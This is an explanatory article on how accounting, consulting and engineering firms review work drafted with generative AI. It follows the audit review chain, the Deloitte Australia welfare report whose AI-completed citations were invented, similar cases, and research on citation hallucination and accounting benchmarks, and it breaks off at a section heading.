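# Quality control in professional firms that use generative AI in client work

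## How professional firms check work before it reaches a client

Quality control in a professional firm is the set of checks made on a piece of work before it reaches the client. Accounting, consulting and engineering firms sell work such as audit opinions, reports, valuations, calculations and drawings. The finished product is called the deliverable, and the job that produces it, for one client on agreed terms, is called an engagement. Clients can seldom check a deliverable themselves because they lack the knowledge they hired the firm for. Other people may rely on it too, such as a bank that lends on audited accounts or a contractor who builds from an engineer's drawings. The firm therefore checks its own work first, mostly by having a second, more senior person read it.

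Firms designed these checks for work done by people. Many of their staff now use generative AI for part of the research, arithmetic or writing, and that work goes through the same checks.

### One report, from draft to release

Audit has the fullest written rules, so it is the easiest case to follow. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) is the regulator that sets and enforces audit standards in Britain. Its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 220* (2021) contains the rules for checking work on a single audit.

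Suppose a firm audits a kitchen appliance maker that has set aside £4 million for future warranty claims. A junior auditor, the preparer, has to find out whether that amount is reasonable. The preparer collects five years of claims, tests a sample against invoices, recomputes the total and writes a memo that cites the accounting rule on provisions and a trade study of failure rates. The preparer trusts some things from the start, chiefly the firm's templates and software.

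The memo then goes to a reviewer, here an audit manager. Under the standard, more experienced members of the team review the work of less experienced ones. The manager considers whether the work followed the firm's procedures, whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the memo supports its conclusion and whether anything in it needs a specialist or the partner. The firm largely decides how detailed the review is, and its policies may call for a review of every working paper or only selected ones. Review can also be lighter when the work is familiar, for instance when the same person did it last year and little has changed. In practice, the manager will probably trace a few figures back to the spreadsheet. The manager is less likely to look up the trade study to check that it gives the failure rate in the memo, because the memo cites the study and the preparer has presumably read it.

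The engagement partner reviews the work next. The partner signs the report and remains responsible for the engagement even when delegating tasks. The partner must review the financial statements, the audit report and the documents on significant matters and significant judgements, and must determine that the evidence supports the opinion. Under the FRC standard, however, the partner "need not review all audit documentation". A £4 million estimate may well count as a significant judgement, in which case the partner reads the memo but not the sampled invoices. The partner may ordinarily depend on the firm's policies and resources, including its programme for developing and maintaining approved technology, unless experience or an inspection finding suggests that they are not working.

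An audit report cannot be released until the partner dates it. The partner may not do so until the team has resolved any differences of opinion and, where the engagement requires it, someone outside the team has completed a further review.

Each person in this sequence has seen less of the raw material than the one before. The preparer handled invoices, the manager mostly read working papers, and the partner read a memo and asked questions about it. Consulting and engineering firms follow a similar sequence with different titles. In consulting, an analyst drafts, a manager edits and a partner approves. In engineering, a designer does the calculation, a checker reviews it and a licensed engineer seals the drawing.

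### Engagement quality review

An engagement quality review is a check by someone outside the engagement team. International rules require it for audits of listed companies, and for other engagements where the law or the firm's own view of the risks calls for it. *International Standard on Quality Management (ISQM) 2, Engagement Quality Reviews*, issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, governs these reviews. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, has its own standard, *AS 1220*. It applies to every audit under the board's standards, to reviews of interim financial information and to certain reports on brokers and dealers. In each case the reviewer must give "concurring approval" before the firm issues its report.

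Under IAASA's *International Standard on Quality Management (Ireland) 2* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard, an engagement quality reviewer examines the team's significant judgements rather than redoing its work. The reviewer may be a partner, someone else in the firm or a person from outside it, but not a member of the engagement team, and a former engagement partner must wait at least two years before taking the role. The reviewer reads what the team and the firm have reported about the engagement, discusses the significant judgements with the partner, and then reviews selected documents behind those judgements. This review covers the basis for each judgement, whether the documents support the conclusion, and whether the conclusion is appropriate. The reviewer has no duty to gather evidence, and the review is not meant to establish whether the engagement as a whole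 complied with professional standards. For audits of listed companies, banks and insurers in Ireland, the reviewer must assess whether the partner "could reasonably have come to" the opinion in the draft report.

The American reviewer similarly talks with the team and reads its files. Under PCAOB standards, the reviewer should judge whether the documents they read show a proper response to the significant risks and support the team's conclusions.

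For the appliance maker, the quality reviewer might ask the partner why the team accepted the company's forecast of future claims and whether anyone challenged it. If the answer is weak, the team gathers more evidence. The reviewer does not recompute the £4 million, and would most likely miss a wrong reference in a paragraph that supports no significant judgement.

### Where the duty to check comes from

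Auditors follow these steps because the law backs them and regulators inspect the results. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, for example, issued *ASQM 2 Engagement Quality Reviews* under a statutory power. The *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) from IFIAR, the international forum of audit regulators, describes inspections of both individual audits and a firm's system of quality management, meaning its firm-wide policies and procedures for meeting professional standards. ISQM 1 governs those systems internationally, and QC 1000 governs them in the United States.

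The PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* covers only a firm's work under the board's own standards. ISQM 1 is broader, covering audits and reviews of financial statements and "other assurance or related services engagements". "Related services" is a technical term for jobs such as compiling accounts, or carrying out a list of procedures agreed with the client and reporting the findings. ISQM 1 does not cover advice on strategy or on buying a computer system.

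Most countries do not license management consultants, and no public inspector reads their files, so most consulting rests on contract. The firm promises certain work to a certain standard, and the general law usually adds a duty of reasonable skill and care. A firm may also adopt a voluntary standard such as ISO 9001, the general-purpose standard for quality management, and a client may write that into the contract. Some consultants also have professional duties of their own. A qualified accountant who moves from audit to consulting, for example, remains bound by the profession's code of ethics. In June 2026 CCAB, the umbrella body for British and Irish accountancy institutes, published a draft on how that code applies to AI. The *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) says that accountants should not "recklessly" associate themselves with AI outputs that they have not adequately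 validated.

In engineering, a named individual is responsible for the work. State law in the United States and provincial law in Canada reserve certain work for licensed engineers. The engineer puts a personal seal on the drawings or calculations, and may do so only after having "responsible charge" of them, which means direct control and personal responsibility. A licensing board can revoke the engineer's licence. Britain has no general licence of this kind, so it relies more on contracts and building regulation.

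One large firm can work under all three regimes at the same time. It may audit a bank, advise a ministry on procurement and, through an engineering arm, design a substation. A report's title does not determine which rules apply. In the auditing standards, for example, an "assurance" review is one in which a practitioner gathers evidence and issues a formal conclusion, so that someone other than the party responsible for the subject can have more confidence in it. Governments and consultants also use the word loosely, for a health check on a project or an IT system. The engagement terms and the standards that the firm states it followed show which kind of review a report describes. Two reports with the same title could have had quite different checks, a full set of audit-style procedures for one and whatever the partner thought sensible for the other.

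### Generative AI, language models and agents

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images or computer code, in response to an instruction called a prompt. A large language model is a type of generative AI that works with text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns statistical patterns that it uses to compose answers piece by piece. On its own, a model relies on its training and the prompt. Many products add a search engine or a store of the firm's documents so that the model can work from current sources.

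An AI agent takes a goal and carries out a series of steps towards it, with some freedom to choose them. For example, it might search for documents, read them, run a calculation and write up the result without a new instruction each time. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for a person who directs, authorises or reviews such a system's actions or outputs while it is running. That person prompts each action and can look at each answer when using a simple chatbot, but may set an agent's goal and then review its work only at certain points.

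The FRC sorts the faults of language models into five kinds: hallucinations (invented information), omissions, distortions of meaning or emphasis, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. Any of them can get into a deliverable at several points, and in the warranty memo there would be at least seven such points.

| Stage of the work | What the preparer might ask of the AI | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
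| Research | Find the accounting rule and published failure rates | It cites a study that does not exist |
| Analysis | Explain the trend in five years of claims | It treats a one-off product recall as a trend |
| Calculation | Work out the expected cost of claims | It uses the wrong year's figures |
| Summarising | Condense a 60-page supplier contract | It leaves out the clause that caps the supplier's liability |
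| Drafting | Write the memo from notes | It gives one total in the text and another in the conclusion |
| Formatting | Put the memo into the firm's template and tidy the wording | It turns "may" into "will" |
| Checking | Compare the memo with its sources | It passes a false reference as sound |

A system may contain an ordinary calculator or a rules-based script next to the language model, and the FRC treats these as separate components with their own risks. A total from the calculator looks the same on the page as one that the model wrote as text. Formatting is the stage that people are least likely to think of as AI work. However, *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, lists the use of AI to improve communication in documents as a matter for auditors to consider, alongside tools that take part in the audit itself. An agent can complete most of the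 stages in the table in one run, so the reviewer receives the end product after the intermediate steps are done.

### How much these firms use it

The FRC says in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that audit firms are adopting generative and agentic AI "at pace", but it gives no figure. Among the large firms, PwC and Deloitte are adopting agents for tasks such as analysing financial statements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026).

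The best numbers come from a quarterly survey of American workers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that 69.5% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026, up from 52.4% a year earlier. This industry group includes accounting, consulting and engineering firms, but also law firms, advertising agencies and software houses. Bick and colleagues also found that use in business and financial operations occupations rose from 41.8% to 60.3% over the same year, though many of those people work inside ordinary companies and have no outside clients. In architecture and engineering occupations, the rate was 63.1% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 48.2% one quarter earlier. A jump that large suggests a small sample, so the exact level may be unreliable.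 Across all workers, the rate was 45% in May 2026.

People who answer yes to that question may use AI for drafting every day or only for an occasional email, and they may use it only on work that no client sees. HPAC's *Survey*, a trade-magazine report on engineering firms, put AI use at 81% in marketing and sales and at 36% in design and project delivery. Surveys can also undercount AI use, because people do not always notice the AI built into their other software. For that reason, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) treat their figures in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* as a lower bound.

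The same paper breaks down generative AI use by task, for workers in all occupations between August 2025 and May 2026. Among people whose job includes the task, 60.7% used generative AI to prepare research reports, 57.5% to analyse data for trends, 50.1% to research laws and precedents, and 7.9% to check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance. Bick and colleagues had expected about 28% for checking, based on what the technology could do, and suggest that regulation, privacy and liability may hold people back. These figures are not specific to audit managers or engineering checkers, but if those jobs resemble the rest of the economy, people have adopted AI much faster for preparing work than for reviewing it.

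## Consulting and accounting reports issued with AI errors

The fullest record of AI errors getting past a firm's checks concerns a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the federal government in 2025. Complaints about a consultant's work usually stay between the firm and its client, but two government departments released letters and emails about this job under freedom of information law, so outsiders can follow it from the order to the refund.

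### What the client ordered and where Deloitte used AI

The client was the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which runs the Targeted Compliance Framework. Under this framework, unemployed people can lose benefit payments if they miss appointments or do not look for work. A computer system applies most of the rules. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), about 641,000 people a month were subject to these conditions in late 2024. Welfare automation was already controversial in Australia because an earlier scheme, known as robodebt, had unlawfully claimed debts from benefit recipients based on automated calculations.

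On 23 December 2024 the department ordered an independent review of whether the system followed the law and government policy. Deloitte had to deliver a Statement of Assurance, which it issued on 18 June 2025, and a longer Final Report, which it issued on 4 July. The fee was about A$440,000.

The word "assurance" was used loosely here. In the corrected version of the Statement, Deloitte described its services as advisory and said it had not followed the Australian auditing and assurance standards. The audit rules on review therefore did not apply, and the report went through whatever checks the contract and Deloitte's own policies required. Deloitte also said it had not independently verified its outside sources, including academic literature, except where it noted otherwise.

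Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed to AI analysis of the system's computer code after assessing a Deloitte proposal that covered the tools, risks and safeguards. For this work the team used ChatGPT-based tools that the client licensed and hosted on its own cloud account.

The team also used AI for two jobs that the client had not approved. It did both at the end of the review, shortly before Deloitte issued the documents, and the firm called them "publishing related tasks". The team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house platform, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o models. For one job, it pasted in a summary it had already prepared of *Amato v Commonwealth*, the leading court case on robodebt, and asked for a shorter version. For the other, it supplied its full source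 list and draft citations and asked for the citations to be completed and formatted according to a style guide.

A language model asked to complete a citation, rather than just format the details already there, may have to supply a missing title, year or page number. It will often produce a plausible one whether or not it is correct.

### Invented books and an invented quotation

The client had looked over the draft before delivery. On 1 July an official emailed Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, of which nine concerned broken web links and three concerned page numbers (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The official also proposed that the client send comments by Wednesday of that week and that Deloitte fix the formatting on Thursday and deliver the report on Friday.

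One of the faulty links was in footnote 47. In the issued report, the next footnote cites a nonexistent 2021 book, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The footnote has no web link, so clicking on links would not have exposed the error. Deloitte had already cited the book in the original June Statement, which was released before the Final Report and is online as the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*. The statement gave the book as one of only two examples of the academic literature that the team had reviewed.

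Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, first exposed the fake references, according to *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* in HCAMag. On 22 August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* asked about two books and two articles cited in the report. The books were attributed to Crawford, and the articles to Carolyn Adams and Terry Carney. Crawford confirmed that neither of her books existed, and the Adams article did not appear to exist either. Carney had written an article in the journal, volume and year that Deloitte gave, but under a different title.

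The Carney reference also raised a question of substance. Deloitte had cited the article to support a recommendation to build the computer system from modular parts, but the journalist pointed out that Carney argues against excessively restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic in nature" and that a modular system would leave more room for human judgement in individual cases. That reasoning may be sound, but it is Deloitte's own, and a reader who followed the footnote would have expected to find it in Carney.

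Deloitte first treated the matter as clerical. In a draft media statement that afternoon, it said that the content of each article was accurate and that a few titles did not fully match their sources. The department declined to approve the statement. That evening, Deloitte wrote that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only" and enclosed eleven corrected entries.

Five days later the newspaper asked about the body of the report. Deloitte had attributed a two-sentence statement about the burden of proving a debt to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders in *Amato*. The orders contain neither the statement nor those paragraphs. The report also misspelled the judge's name, placed a different quotation in the wrong paragraph, and three times gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case. The report reviewed whether a system complied with the law,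 and these errors were visible in its legal reasoning.

The released papers include a line-by-line check of the references, apparently done by the department. The checker marked roughly a third of the Final Report's 140 or so entries for further review and could not find the source for about twenty. Several of those twenty cite the same invented work. Many of the other problems are ordinary mistakes that a person could have made, such as swapped initials, an outdated version of a guide, or a report numbered 3 instead of 2. One entry cites sections of the Social Security (Administration) Act that do not exist.

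Even this dedicated check missed an error. Deloitte had attributed the same real article by Carney to a Monash University journal in the Statement and to a University of New South Wales journal in the Final Report, and the checker marked both entries "Accurate". The corrected Statement attributes it to the New South Wales journal.

### Corrections, disclosure and the refund

In its letter of 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that generative AI had produced inaccurate citations and that a further review had found more errors. It argued that none of this was a "Significant Event", the contract's term for something serious enough to require formal notice. It also wrote that it had told the client the nature and cause of the errors.

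The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), disputed that last point in a reply dated 8 September, which it released in a second set of papers. In the reply, Deputy Secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised immediately but had never attributed the errors to AI. She noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked it to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. HCAMag reported that Deloitte corrected its statement to the Department of Finance on 12 September.

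Corrected versions of both documents followed on 26 September, after a review directed by Deloitte's chief risk officer. The firm told officials it had used no AI for this review. It had amended the citations, revised the *Amato* summary and edited for grammar and clarity. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

Deloitte also added a disclosure about AI to the method section of the Final Report. The *Australian Financial Review* reported in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) that the new passage described a tool based on GPT-4o, licensed by the department, for "traceability and documentation gaps". This was the code analysis that the client had approved. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte did not mention adding any disclosure of the citation and summary work, where the known errors arose. A reader of the new method section could easily assume that the errors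 came from the code analysis.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a new version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) on 3 October 2025, announcing "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" on the review's web page. It replaced that version on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections".

Rudge objected to how Deloitte had corrected the references. In several places the firm had replaced one invented source with five or more real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claims had never been based on specific evidence. The documents partly support this. The Statement's footnote about academic literature went from two works to nine. The Final Report had cited the invented Crawford book six times, each with a different page range, and Deloitte's list of 22 August replaced all six citations with a single book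 chapter and no page numbers. Deloitte also replaced the Adams article on social security with a real article by Adams about the structure of the information commissioner's office.

Deloitte could answer that its main evidence was the computer code, the department's documents and interviews with staff, and that the literature was background. That main evidence may well be enough to support the recommendations, but if so, the footnotes to the literature made the report look better supported than it was.

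Deloitte repaid the final instalment, about 22% of the fee. According to a press release from the Australian Greens, who had pressed for a tougher response, the Department of Finance admitted at a Senate hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media (*Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025). By December the partner responsible was leaving the firm, the *Australian Financial Review* reported (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025). The head of the client department told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, though she did not know how many.

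The Department of Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, which could lead to further repayments. It was also reviewing the firm's listing as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The government had begun asking for disclosure of AI use in its consulting contracts.

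### Two accounts of the review

Deloitte gave two different explanations of how the errors got through. On 2 September it wrote that everyone on the team had received training in responsible use of AI, including the importance of reviewing all outputs against source materials. It said the team had reviewed AI output before using it, in line with that training, and had corrected some errors but not all. On 14 October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, said in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion".

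Both statements could be true if, for example, team members read through the output without the more senior check that the firm's policy required. Or Deloitte might have believed its September account at the time and learned otherwise from the chief risk officer's review, which it completed between the two letters.

If competent reviewers compared the citations with the sources and still approved one to a book that does not exist, the review method is at fault and will probably fail at other firms. If nobody made the comparison, the case is little evidence of whether the method works, and the firm's problem is getting people to follow it under deadline. Deloitte did not explain in either letter who reviewed the output, whether that person opened any sources, which process the team had skipped, or whether the engagement partner approved the text before or after the AI step. A partner who had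 read a sound draft in June could have signed off a report whose footnotes changed afterwards.

Deloitte wrote in September that the team had reviewed the output of MyAssist and of the code-analysis tools. It also listed ChatGPT among the tools for the publishing tasks, but did not mention a review of what ChatGPT produced. This may be loose drafting. HCAMag treats this ChatGPT as the public version, outside the client's secure environment, because an internal email contrasts the two.

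It is also unclear how some of the errors arose from the tasks that Deloitte described. The invented Crawford book fits its account well, because it has the same publisher and year as the chapter that Deloitte later named as the correct source. The model may have invented a title to complete a partial citation. The Adams article is harder to explain this way, because it shares only an author with its replacement. The quotation in *Amato* is even harder to explain, because the team asked only for a shorter version of a summary that it had already prepared. Either the model added the quotation while shortening the text, or the prepared summary already contained it, in which case the error entered earlier than Deloitte indicated.

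AI may also have had a larger part in the references. The web addresses in two footnotes of the Final Report ended in stray repetitions of a website's name, followed by "+2" or "+10". ChatGPT displays similar labels next to web sources in its answers. The formatting suggests that someone may have copied references from a chatbot's search results, but Deloitte described no such search in its September letter.

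Deloitte's admission that its review had missed errors covered the code-analysis tools as well as MyAssist. All the errors that became public were in citations and the court case, which outsiders could look up. Of the AI work, the code analysis bore most directly on the findings but has had the least outside scrutiny, because Rudge and the newspaper did not have the code. In its letter of 26 September, Deloitte confirmed its findings but did not report that anyone had repeated the code analysis or checked it against the system.

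### Other reports for paying clients

Clients and journalists have since questioned Deloitte's work for three other public bodies. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described false sources in a report on the shortage of doctors and nurses in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The Independent, the local news site that had investigated the report, followed up the case in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026). Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI selectively, to support a small number of research citations.

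The mayor of Wellington, New Zealand, criticised a Deloitte review of the city council's staffing (Cross, 2026, *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*). The Western Australian government asked Deloitte for a refund over a report on universities (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

| Report and client | Errors | Evidence that AI was involved | What followed |
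|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework review, Australian government, A$440,000 | Invented works, an invented quotation, wrong references to a case and a statute | Deloitte named the tools and the tasks | Two replacement versions; A$97,587 repaid; partner leaving |
| Health workforce report, Newfoundland and Labrador, C$1.6 million | Several invented studies under real researchers' names | Deloitte acknowledged AI use for some citations | Deloitte helped the government draft its response to The Independent; a watchdog said it could not investigate |
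| "Future Fit Pōneke" staffing review, Wellington City Council, NZ$435,000 | Staff counted twice; expenses overstated by NZ$21.5 million | The mayor's claim that AI wrote "large chunks" | No refund offered by early September 2026 |
| Report on universities, Western Australia | Invented references and wrong sums | Stanciuc describes the report as AI-aided | State government seeking a refund in October 2026 |

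The Newfoundland case resembles the welfare report most closely. A real researcher's name makes an invented study more convincing, because a reviewer who knows the field will recognise the name and may not check that the study exists. The name also lets outsiders check easily, by asking the researcher.

The Wellington case is weaker evidence about AI. People counted staff twice in spreadsheets before language models existed, and the mayor's impression of the prose cannot establish who or what did the arithmetic. The NZ$21.5 million matters to the council whatever the cause. Cross also notes a warning in the report's fine print to validate its assumptions and not to rely on it for decisions. Such a disclaimer may limit the firm's liability, but it leaves the checking to a client who paid for expert work.

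The Western Australian report reportedly had both invented references and wrong sums. If AI contributed to both, a firm that responded to the earlier cases by checking every footnote would still have missed the AI errors in the sums.

### Research that firms publish themselves

In 2026 outsiders also questioned research that EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture had published under their own names. Firms publish such papers, usually for free, to show expertise and attract business. No client orders the work, so there is no fee to refund, and normally no engagement partner is responsible for it. The review rules for audits do not cover these papers either.

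An invented source in a marketing paper is direct evidence of how a firm checks its publicity, but only indirect evidence of how it checks client work. The same staff may write both with the same tools, and errors in marketing papers can also spread to client reports. When a consultant cites another firm's paper in a client report, a reviewer may confirm that the paper exists without noticing that it cites an invented source.

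GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found several of the cases. Its commercial interest matters less when it claims that a cited book does not exist, because anyone can check this by searching a library catalogue or asking the author. Whether AI invented the book has to be inferred unless the firm admits it. It is hard to explain a nonexistent book cited with page numbers as a clerical error, though a wrong year or a misspelled name could easily be one. A long list of suspect references may include both invented sources and clerical errors.

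Commercial interest most affects which papers a seller of detection software checks and which results it publishes. The seller gains from finding errors at famous firms but gains little from announcing that a paper was clean. Readers can't estimate how common the errors are without knowing how many papers the seller searched, how it chose them and how many passed.

### Why incident counts say little about error rates

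The Australian welfare report alone shows that AI errors can end up in reports issued by a large firm that trains its staff, runs an approved in-house tool and has a policy of reviewing AI output. The number of known cases is much less informative, because it depends heavily on where people have looked for errors.

All four paid reports in the table came from Deloitte. Deloitte may have weaker controls than its competitors, but publicity could produce the same pattern. After the welfare report, the Department of Finance wrote to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the previous year to ask about the quality of its work. Journalists had a reason to read the firm's other reports too. If they had searched other firms' reports as thoroughly, they might have found as many errors. Deloitte is also very large, so even at an average error rate it would have more cases than a small firm.

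The clients in these cases were all public bodies, whose reports may reach taxpayers, journalists and academics with reason to check them. A company that buys a market study or advice on an acquisition usually keeps it confidential, so no outside expert reads the footnotes. If the company finds an error, it may prefer to negotiate a discount privately rather than dispute the work in public. The public cases therefore do not show whether few or many confidential reports cite invented sources.

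Of the FRC's five kinds of language-model fault, a hallucinated reference is the easiest for an outsider to find, because checking it takes only the published report and a search engine. To find an omission, such as a contract summary that leaves out the liability cap, the reader needs the contract. Finding a faulty calculation may require the client's data, which is perhaps why the complaint about the staffing figures in Wellington came from a mayor. The known cases therefore consist largely of invented references, but this does not show that they are the most common or most costly fault in AI-assisted work.

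None of these cases is an audit. Auditors publish a short report with few references and keep the working papers behind it in the firm's files. If the warranty memo for the appliance maker cited a nonexistent trade study, only the audit team, the firm's own reviewers and perhaps a regulator's inspector, if one selected that file, could discover it. Academics and newspapers, who exposed the errors in the Australian welfare report, would never see the memo.

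## Where review procedures assume a human author

No reviewer can redo all of a colleague's work, so reviewers take shortcuts, such as not opening the warranty memo's trade study. These shortcuts come from long experience of how people work and where they make mistakes. Review procedures rarely state the assumptions behind the shortcuts, because until recently every preparer was a person. Seven assumptions matter most for AI-drafted work.

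| What the reviewer assumes | What the reviewer therefore checks less |
|---|---|
| The preparer has seen the source cited | Whether the source exists and supports the claim |
| Polished prose and exact detail are signs of care | Passages that are well written and specific |
| Errors gather in the hard parts | Routine sums, lists and summaries |
| The preparer can explain the reasoning when asked | Steps that the file does not set out |
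| The preparer will say what was left undone | Gaps that nobody has flagged |
| Formatting does not change content | Text that someone approved before the final tidying |
| Errors in one file do not predict errors in the next | Other files, after one turns out to be wrong |

### Five kinds of fault

The FRC's five kinds of deficient output get past a reviewer in different ways. Hallucinations add invented material, omissions leave material out, and distortions misstate the meaning, emphasis or implications of something real. For example, the warranty memo might cite a study of commercial ovens as if it covered household ones. Faulty reasoning includes unsupported or illogical arguments and overconfident conclusions. An inconsistency can be a contradiction within a single document or an unexplained change from an earlier output.

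According to the FRC, these faults arise because language models do not understand the text they produce and cannot check its claims against the world on their own. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once, and they attend to it unevenly. A summary of a long contract can therefore leave out a clause even though nobody judged it unimportant.

### The preparer has seen the source

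A person who cites a study has normally seen it, or at least a mention of it. People do cite papers after reading only the abstract or copy references from other people's lists, but inventing a source takes deliberate dishonesty, and few junior staff would risk their careers over a footnote. A person's citation is therefore decent evidence that the source exists. A language model's citation is weaker evidence, because the model can generate one without drawing on any document.

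Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of the answers, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their answers had every detail right. GPT-5.5 got every detail right 48.1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, on 10.2% of all prompts, but it declined to give a reference about half the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented.

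This was a hard test because the prompt required a complete reference for a particular gap. But Deloitte's team used its tools in a similar way when it asked them to complete draft citations for the Australian welfare report.

Models with web search can work from real pages, but they still produce some false references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined ten search-equipped systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed, since the Internet Archive had no record of them. Deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, had a higher rate (10.7%) than ordinary models with search (4.8%). But the two agents differed widely, and OpenAI's rate was only 3.5%.

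A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an error that could easily occur in a consulting report. An AI research system cited a PwC press release for both a billion-dollar investment in AI and a percentage. The press release confirms the investment but does not contain the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article that the system had read but not cited. The percentage may well be right, but a reviewer checking the footnote could not confirm it.

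The newest models also often distort real sources. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted papers, so the true answer was no. The models claimed 43 times that an existing paper had fully or almost fully answered one of these questions, and 34 of those claims were wrong. The papers were real and on the right topic, but differed from the question in several important respects. A consultant would make a similar error by citing a market study of one country as evidence about a whole continent, and a reviewer who only confirmed that the study exists would not notice.

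### Polish and exact detail are signs of care

A human author has to make an effort to give exact details, such as opening the book to find a page range or the contract to find a clause number. People who are careless about substance also tend to be careless about spelling and layout, so an experienced reviewer can often tell from the first page how closely to read the rest.

The FRC suggests reminding audit staff that an AI tool tends to sound fluent and confident even when it is wrong. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that references invented by language models follow the right format, suit their context and are nearly indistinguishable from real ones until someone looks them up.

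A partial check can miss citation errors. When the models tested by Topaz and colleagues named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. Typically, the first author was real and the model had invented the others. A reviewer who checked only the journal, year and first author would miss the invented names. In one case, a model gave the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

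Recent sources can also mislead reviewers, who usually take them as a sign that the preparer has kept up with the subject. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invented references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. Training data contains little or nothing published near or after the end of a model's training, so a model without a search engine has few real recent papers to cite.

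Suppose a report on a building's foundations gives the soil's strength as 187 kilopascals and cites a numbered table in the site investigation. An engineering reviewer would probably take 187 for a measurement, whereas "about 200" would look like an estimate. But a language model can produce 187 as easily as 200, whether or not anyone measured the soil.

Meeting every item on a checklist is not a much better sign of care. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a set of 120 legal tasks, gives no credit to a document that meets every item on the marking list but contains a material hallucination. Without that rule, such a document would get full marks.

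### Errors gather in the hard parts

People seldom make mistakes when copying a date from an invoice, but they often do when deciding whether a claim belongs to this year or the next. Firms therefore assign senior staff to review difficult judgements, and they review routine or familiar work more lightly.

AI errors in accounting also cluster somewhat in the hard parts. *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models do well on basic calculations but become noticeably less accurate as the reasoning gets longer. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested whether models could write a company's journal entries from records of its cryptocurrency transactions. In the best of three attempts, all of the quantities and 97.8% of the amounts were right, but the best model passed only 56.8% of the tasks within three attempts. The remaining errors were mainly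 wrong accounts and missing lines.

The most detailed evidence comes from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten simulated companies. Accountants wrote a marking list for each task, averaging about 14 points. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the points, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier models had scored badly, and developers have released newer models since the study appeared in July, so these results do not give typical error rates. Faulty reasoning was the main cause of most failures the researchers classified.

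Some of the failures were in steps that a reviewer would be unlikely to think of checking. In a hotel's accounts, GPT-5.6 Sol subtracted out-of-order rooms from a count of room-nights that should have stayed fixed. In 7 of the 74 failures that Benchek and colleagues classified, the model reached a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. A reviewer who recomputed the difficult figure but didn't check how the conclusion used it would miss this kind of error.

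One correct result from a model is also poor evidence that the next will be correct, whereas an accountant who reconciled an account correctly in November will normally do so again in December. Benchek and colleagues ran every task eight times with each model. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% of the tasks completely at least once, more than any other model, but no model solved more than 2.6% of them completely all eight times. These hard tasks probably exaggerate the difference.

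### The preparer can explain the reasoning

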